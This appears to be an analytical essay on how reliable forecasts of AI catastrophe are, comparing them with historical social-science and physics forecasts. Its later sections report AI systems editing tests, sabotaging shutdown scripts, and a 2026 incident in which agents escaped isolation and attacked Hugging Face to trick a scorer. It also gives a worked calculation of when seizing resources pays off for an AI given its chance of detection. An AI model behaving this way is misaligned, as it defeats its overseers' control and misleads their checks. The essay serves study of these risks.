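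Others compare arguments about advanced AI with a broader class of predictions. Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, reports that a contributor to the forum LessWrong grouped belief in an intelligence explosion with "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", which the contributor thought had never come true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) discusses why so many people keep expecting technology to destroy civilization, though it says readers should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

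Ben Garfinkel found that most arguments for the risk of an existential AI accident relied on abstractions such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Grba (2025) says in *Insidious Imaginaries* that vague theoretical assumptions have encouraged bold predictions, including optimistic ones, since the field began.

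A forecast's resemblance to an old prophecy is weak evidence against it, because people also used dramatic language to predict disasters that did happen. Patel's objection is stronger because it repeats Mill's worry about overlooked causes, and nobody can tell from a list of causes whether one is missing.

Yudkowsky's reply is that the outside view works only for some problems. He distinguishes three situations:

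| Situation | Example | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| People can predict every part precisely | The path of the first moon rocket | Calculate the result, even without a precedent |
| Many past cases have similar causes | A student's next homework assignment | Use the record of past cases |
| The underlying causes have changed | An AI that improves itself | Reason about causes, and draw only rough conclusions with lopsided support |

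Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, so it gives little information about the pace of progress once machines that think a million times faster replace them. He is confident that progress would speed up, but not that it would follow any particular curve.

Yudkowsky wondered how often reasoning about causes had beaten extrapolation when the two conflicted, and could not think of a historical case. Economics has several, including Friedman's forecast about inflation, McFadden's about BART, and Figura and Waller's about vacancies in 2022. But Ehrlich's forecast did worse than extrapolating from rising harvests, and Samuelson's theory did worse than the precedent of 1918. Each of the successful forecasters had some evidence about the new conditions, such as Brazil's experience of inflation in Friedman's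 case.

### Features of the hits and misses

The table compares nine earlier forecasts. "Allowed for adaptation" means that the theory included how people would respond to the changes it described.

| Forecast | Result | Main quantities measured | Premises tested separately | Allowed for adaptation | Events | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman: inflation keeps rising if policy holds unemployment too low | Right | Partly | Partly | Yes | Many | Direction |
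| Fama and Sharpe: the average active fund trails the market | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many | Direction |
| McFadden: 6.3% of commuters will use BART | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes | One | Size |
| Collins: the Soviet empire will break up | Right, sooner than he expected | Partly | Partly | No | One | Direction |
| Marx: workers in advanced economies will overthrow capitalism | Wrong | No | No | No | A few | Direction |
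| Hagen: 8 million unemployed in early 1946 | Wrong | Yes | Partly | No | One | Size and date |
| Ehrlich: hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | Wrong | Partly | No | No | One | Size and date |
| Berger: only small sects will survive by the 21st century | Wrong | Partly | No | No | One | Date |
| Mearsheimer: Ukraine will keep its nuclear weapons | Wrong | Yes | No | Partly | One | Outcome |

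The successful forecasts differ from the failed ones most clearly in how well they accounted for people adapting. Friedman's workers learn to expect inflation, and Fama's traders buy a cheap share until it is no longer cheap. Ehrlich gave too little weight to what farmers and plant breeders could do, and Marx underestimated what voters and trade unions could win. The quality of the data mattered less than one might expect, since Hagen's forecast failed even though he had much better data than Friedman. All three forecasts that gave a date also failed.

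These patterns are only suggestive. The cases are famous, and anyone who knows how a forecast turned out can easily find a feature that explains it. Some entries are also debatable. For example, Marx expected employers to adapt, but he did not expect governments to.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was almost impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later wrote up a full calculation in a 1946 report.

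The fire can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. At these temperatures, air loses energy mainly because fast electrons radiate it away, at a rate physicists could calculate. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate far higher than they thought realistic. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at about 100 billion degrees, where losses were 1.6 times gains, and no bomb under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. They still called for further work because the argument was complicated and had too little experimental support.

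Physicists can overlook causes too. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react.

| Feature | Burning the atmosphere | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main quantities measured | Mostly, with a pessimistic limit for the one that was not | Some abilities, but not how far an AI's goals depart from its developers' |
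| Premises tested separately | The laws of radiation and collisions, yes | Partly, on weaker systems |
| Adaptation | Nitrogen does not respond to forecasts | Developers, governments and perhaps the AI respond |
| Events | One explosion, made up of very many similar collisions | Possibly one decisive event |
| Claim | No fire at any temperature | Disaster if someone builds it, with no date |

On most of these features, the AI arguments are closer to social theory. The most important difference is that the physicists had a pessimistic limit. They did not know the fusion rate, but they could show that their answer would be the same for any plausible value. Nobody has a corresponding proof for AI, which would show that disaster follows, or does not follow, whatever goals training produces within some measured range. Bostrom's claim that any goal is possible is much weaker than a limit on which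 goals are likely.

AI has one advantage over societies as a subject for theory, because researchers can copy a system, run it thousands of times under different conditions and examine its internal workings. Nobody could rerun Germany in 1918 to see whether the revolution Marx predicted was close. How useful these experiments are depends on whether results from weak systems carry over to strong ones, which is disputed.

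### Agents who take available gains

In their successful forecasts, Friedman and Fama both assumed that people take gains they can see, and neither needed to know what people wanted the gains for. A trader will sell a share they think is overpriced whether they are saving for retirement or a yacht. Instrumental convergence also predicts what agents do without specifying their final goals. Freitas-Groff (2023) points out in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that it implies people and other existing intelligent beings should also seek resources and try to survive. They mostly do, although people also turn down promotions, give away money and retire early.

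Prices become accurate even if only some traders exploit a mistake, whereas the argument about AI concerns what a particular system will do, so a few exceptions would matter. If companies ran thousands of different powerful systems, the argument would be closer to the market case, because one system that seized resources might be enough to cause disaster.

A more serious difference is that economists expect competition to remove the gains, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect one agent to take and keep them because nobody can compete. The success of the efficient-market forecast therefore supports their assumption that agents seek gains, but not their assumption that rivals will fail to stop them.

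Whether an AI would gain from taking more resources also depends on the risk involved, much as Grossman and Stiglitz showed that the incentive to research shares depends on the cost of the research. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of completing a task. Taking over more computers would raise this to 98%, but there is a 10% chance that its operators would notice and shut it down. Its chance of success would then be 0.9 × 98%, or about 88%, so it should leave the computers alone. Taking them helps only if the risk of shutdown is below about 3%. AI systems have more reason to take resources as they become harder to catch, but in this example an ordinary system has a reason to behave well.

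Structural realism is probably the closest match in social science to the AI argument. Waltz and Mearsheimer argued that states with very different governments all seek security, because a state that does not survive cannot pursue any other aim. The theory's forecasts did much worse than Friedman's or Fama's. Ukraine, for example, gave up its warheads, partly because it had more pressing needs. A defender of the AI argument can reply that states have to live with strong neighbours and a superintelligence would not. That may be true, but the argument then depends on the premise that an AI could become so much stronger than everyone else.

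### Choosing a reference class

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated these questions with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson counted four earlier jumps in growth. He estimated that animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the modern economy doubles about every 15 years. He thought another jump might come within a century and cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, but he expected the gains to be spread across an economy. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, and estimated that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

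Yudkowsky objected that grouping farming with self-improving AI already assumes most of the conclusion. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates by noting that other people who drank it died, or by knowing that it blocks the signals between nerves and muscles. The second method would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Hanson answered that everyone reasons about new things with abstractions taken from old ones, and that the useful question is whether an abstraction suits the purpose. He said that thousands of researchers had tested the ideas of growth economics over decades, whereas few people had adopted the ideas Yudkowsky had worked out himself.

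Yudkowsky later named the problem "reference class tennis". Someone who compares self-improving AI with biblical prophecy will expect nothing to happen. Someone who compares it with the invention of farming will expect growth to speed up across the whole economy, and someone who compares it with the origin of life will expect almost everything to change. After the event, everyone will know which comparison was right. Hanson replied that he had never treated his comparison as the end of the discussion.

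The same dispute continued later in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, where Hanson complains that his opponent offers no way to estimate rates of progress except an appeal to uncertainty. His opponent answers that computer science can establish some properties of an unprecedented future from first principles. Hanson's complaint seems fair, because a proof that a dangerous design exists does not show how soon anyone will find it.

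Freitas-Groff tried using many classes at once. The table shows some of his weighted averages for the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives.

| Reference class | Frequency of extinction or serious failure | A reason to doubt the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Other species after a much more intelligent one appears | 6.7% | The causes of extinction may differ |
| Threatening inventions | 3.9% | No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the figure depends on the starting assumption |
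| Consumer products with serious defects | 2.3% | A faulty car is very unlike an AI with the wrong goals |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | It requires extrapolating from small accidents to billions of deaths |
| Asteroids and other known threats to humanity | 0.005% | Asteroids do not pursue goals |

The estimated chance that the next invention will be disastrous depends heavily on how past inventions are counted. Freitas-Groff used a standard rule that estimates this chance as 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless cases. Seven harmless inventions give about 6%, and eighty give about 0.6%. He counted inventions both singly and in broad categories, and his results range from 0.61% to 6.33%.

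He estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. The average share of resources under AI control was 16% to 26%. He argues that the exercise is useful even if people disagree about the classes, because it shows which one a high or low estimate depends on. Anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than not has to rely heavily on what humans did to other animals, and even for that class his figures range from 0 to 67%. This is a reasonable defence, but the top of his range for extinction is more than 1,600 times the bottom, which gives a government little help in deciding what to do.

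Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject estimates of the probability of extinction from AI altogether. They say a forecaster can justify a probability by past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement. Asteroid risk can be estimated from both past cases and theory, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate the effects of large ones. They argue that extinction caused by AI has no close precedents and no comparable theory. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

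A good forecasting record cannot settle disagreements about rare events, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes errors in their probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. With Brier scores, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

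Defenders of forecasting answer that people who refuse to give probabilities still act on implicit ones, and that estimates can improve as evidence arrives. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. But they had new evidence from troop movements every week and could draw on many earlier wars. Forecasts about advanced AI can improve in the same way only if people can agree on signs that would appear before a disaster.

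### Confident forecasts of safety

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They explain in a footnote that people who want governments to restrict freedom must justify their numbers, so possible underestimates matter less for their argument. This is a defensible view about the burden of proof, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

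Barnett and colleagues also make a forecast. They expect developers to make AI safer by finding and fixing problems, as engineers did with cars, planes and electricity, and as OpenAI did with successive language models. Their forecast, too, applies a general account to a case it may not cover. Plane crashes left other people alive to redesign the planes, and the two sides dispute whether the same will hold for AI.

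Some of the earlier cases were confident forecasts of stability that failed. American intelligence said in 1985 that the Soviet system would be stable for the foreseeable future, and many people in Europe thought trade would keep the peace with Russia. If the record of grand theories is a reason to be less than 95% sure of disaster, it is also a reason to be less than 99.9% sure of safety.

Forecasts of no change have often beaten theory, and Tetlock's experts predicted too much change. Someone could cite this record as a reason to expect advanced AI to be safe, but it is unclear what "no change" means here. Humanity has survived every invention so far, and AI systems have also become more capable almost every year. If both trends continue, people will eventually live alongside systems much more capable than themselves, and extending the trends cannot show what happens then.

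## How forecasts about AI have fared so far

Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to check, so judging them depends a little less on whether they resemble social theory or physics. Theorists have published claims about advanced AI since the 1990s, and panels of forecasters have given probabilities for specific AI results since at least 2022. The claims that can be scored so far are about what AI systems can do and how they behave, not whether they will cause a catastrophe.

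### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Two of Yudkowsky's early forecasts failed. In 1999, when he was about twenty, he guessed that nanotechnology, the ability to build machines atom by atom, would arrive by 2010. He thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse it, perhaps destroying the planet, unless a superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his small institute to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

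Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) uses these examples to argue that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of disaster, by then close to 100%, more weight than other researchers' estimates. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. After a long discussion, he also conceded that he had not done enough to support his main conclusion. Because Garfinkel chose the examples selectively, they cannot show how often Yudkowsky is wrong, but they do show that Yudkowsky had been very sure of dramatic forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

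Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that people who break new ground should be expected to have a mixed record, and that cautious people look more reliable only because they never made a big claim that could fail. Garfinkel answered that having an idea first is different from judging how likely it is to be true, and that some people are early because they are overconfident. Ngo is right about which ideas deserve attention, but Garfinkel has the better argument about how likely they are to be true.

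### The small project and the sudden jump

In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described the path to advanced AI that he thought most likely. A small team would combine a few deep insights with published research to write a program that could improve its own code, which would set off an intelligence explosion. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for this scenario. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, he suggested some years of work up to a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement, and more once the AI had nanotechnology.

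One of his reasons was that human genes take up less than a gigabyte of computer storage, so the design of a mind cannot be very long. Another was that a small change in the brain's architecture seems to separate people from chimpanzees, who have no science. Garfinkel has a good reply to the first point, which is that a short program might be enough to produce a mind but still need an enormous amount of computing power.

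AI has since advanced mainly through huge amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of underrating. The leading companies have also stayed close to one another in capability. But Hanson did not foresee modern AI either. He had praised Cyc, a project that tried to give a computer common sense by writing that knowledge down as rules, an approach that now looks like a dead end.

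A sudden jump could still happen if AI systems take over most AI research, but it would probably start in a company with vast data centres. The predictions that it would come from a small team using a modest computer therefore look wrong. This matters for the argument that a single AI could become too strong for anyone to resist, because large companies with similar resources are more likely to keep up with each other than with a small team that has a secret insight.

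### Systems that cheat and exceed their authority

Theory has done better at predicting how AI systems behave. Theorists expected that a system trained to score well on some measure would exploit any flaw in the measure. In 2016 OpenAI described an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. By 2025 developers and evaluators were reporting AI systems that edited the tests meant to check their code, or looked up answers they were not supposed to see.

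These correct forecasts are only weak evidence for the theory in particular. Any manager who has paid staff by a crude target would have expected something similar, and after 2016 so would anyone who extended the trend. A correct forecast supports a theory more when people without the theory thought the event was less likely. Suppose someone is 20% confident in a theory that gave an event a 90% chance. If the event happens, her confidence should rise to only 22% if everyone else gave it an 80% chance, but to 53% if they gave it a 20% chance.

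A more distinctive forecast was that a system with a harmless goal would break rules to reach it. Omohundro warned in 2008 that a chess robot built without precautions would try to break into other machines. Early evidence was mixed. Palisade Research, an evaluator, reported in 2025 that AI systems working through simple maths problems sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind read the systems' written reasoning and concluded that they were confused about what their operators wanted. When his team told them that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the sabotage stopped. Palisade replied that in its own tests some systems had continued the sabotage even after repeated explicit instructions.

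An incident in July 2026 is stronger evidence because nobody staged it. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of them impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concluded that the attacking agents mainly aimed to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

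This is close to what Omohundro described, since the agents' goal was only to pass a test. Someone who thought of AI as a tool that stops when it fails would not have predicted this behavior. Specialists were less surprised by the general pattern. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discussed three incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It came out after the events, so Omohundro's paper deserves more credit as a forecast.

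Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected a few agents to have escaped separately and to have been looking for answers to copy. She had not expected agents to help each other when it did nothing for their own tasks, or to risk their own runs to gather information for the group. This self-sacrifice does not fit well with the idea that agents will try to keep operating. Some of the agents that took these risks had concluded that their own runs could no longer pass, so they had little to lose, but this does not explain every case. The agents also spent days trying to defeat a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running. Instrumental convergence correctly predicted that they would seek access and information, but not how they would cooperate or how well they would judge their situation.

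It is also unclear why the agents behaved this way. The attack may have been a habit learned from training that rewarded similar cheating, in which case developers could perhaps remove it by changing the training. The problem is harder to fix if any sufficiently capable agent would have worked out that breaking in was useful. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) lists among METR's open questions whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. Until this is known, the incident supports the forecast more than the reasoning behind it.

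### Knowing human values and acting on them

Yudkowsky's early writing stressed that human values are complicated and that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong version of them could do terrible harm. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should have made Yudkowsky and his colleagues more optimistic. GPT-4 followed instructions sensibly and mostly stayed within moral limits, which suggests that people can get a usable account of human values from a system too weak to be dangerous.

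Some readers took Barnett to mean that Yudkowsky's group had expected AI systems not to understand human values, and he asked them not to read him that way. The group had always thought that a superintelligence would understand human values perfectly well, but that by then it would be too late to use that knowledge.

Defenders of the older view replied that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. Barnett had already granted this, so the reply does not rebut his claim. A better reply is that an account of human values good enough for a chatbot may fail when a far more powerful system acts on it, because small errors would have large effects. That may be true, but nobody can test it yet. Barnett seems right that one step has turned out easier than the early writing implied. But this settles less than he hoped, as the Hugging Face incident shows. METR found that the agents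 recognised that the attack was unethical as well as unauthorised.

### What experts and superforecasters expected

The best record for the outside view comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or pandemics. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

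| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse. The same rapid improvement in language models explains all four failures, so they are not independent. Someone who had reasonably given that improvement a 10% chance would have missed on every row.

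Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year by a factor of 60, and superforecasters by a factor of 32. Experts on both AI and climate technology had expected faster progress than superforecasters did. That made the AI experts more accurate, but it may reflect specialists' enthusiasm for their own subject as much as better knowledge of it.

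Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a rule that predicted no change and a rule that extended current trends. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have failed badly, so an outside view of AI depends on choosing the right trend to extend.

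The next group of questions comes due in 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI as capable as people across the board) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The benchmark results suggest that both figures are too low, but the forecasters could still be right, because an AI with high benchmark scores may not be able to do a whole job.

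### Graded scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has made unusually detailed forecasts by writing the future as a story. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he described how AI might develop each year until 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checks 35 of his claims and judges 19 fully correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous and 7 wrong. His accuracy was lower for later years, with 7 of 9 claims fully correct for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

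In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become superintelligent. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first year of the story with events:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
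| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The software score had been 72% when they wrote, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. Across all the measures, the group estimates that AI advanced at about 65% of the pace in the story, so a year of the story took about eighteen months. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they calculate that the takeover of AI research and the jump to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

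The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, and some of its choices affect the result. The pace rises to 75% if each prediction counts equally, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power. Progress on one important measure, the length of coding task that AI systems can complete reliably, was on schedule compared with the group's model but a third too slow compared with the graph it first published, which contained an error. The comparison with the graph is fairer because that is what readers saw in 2025.

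Most of the qualitative claims in *AI 2027* also came true, but few of them depended on its distinctive theory. The group itself calls one passage an easy prediction because it was already true on publication, and other claims extended trends that many people could see. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, analyses a 2025 survey whose respondents also expected too much of SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The measure closest to the mechanism in *AI 2027*, how much AI speeds up AI research, was behind schedule, mainly because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping at the time of writing. The date for the central forecast, that AI systems would improve themselves very rapidly, had not yet arrived.

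In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted human-level AI by 2027. An outside grader, in *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), judged three of the essay's eight major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The prediction judged wrong was that freely available models would fade.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

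These results don't show who is right about extinction risk. The tournament's organisers checked whether people who were more accurate on the 38 questions thought AI or other dangers more or less likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Forecasters' underestimates of the speed of progress are a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but not by themselves a reason to think it more dangerous.

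Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence about forecasts of extinction from AI. Suppose several people in 2022 gave different probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100, and each thought the risk was the same every year. The table shows the probability each would have given of humanity surviving the first four years.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Chance of surviving to 2026 |
|---|---|
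| 99% | 79% |
| 50% | 96.5% |
| 3% (median AI expert in the tournament) | 99.8% |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 99.98% |

Someone who started out thinking the first and last views equally likely should now be only 56% confident in the last. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because people who expect disaster mostly expect it after AI systems become much more powerful, not at a steady yearly rate.

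Forecasts of earlier steps are easier to test. In August 2026 Cotra wrote that within six months the most advanced AI agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. She thought this could eventually lead to the agents taking control of the company and more. Her forecast runs to February 2027 and is more specific than the claim that AI systems will seek power. But agents might have this ability without using it, and a hidden group might go unnoticed, so a lack of reports by then would not show that she was wrong. To check the forecast, evaluators would have to test the ability under controlled conditions before that date.
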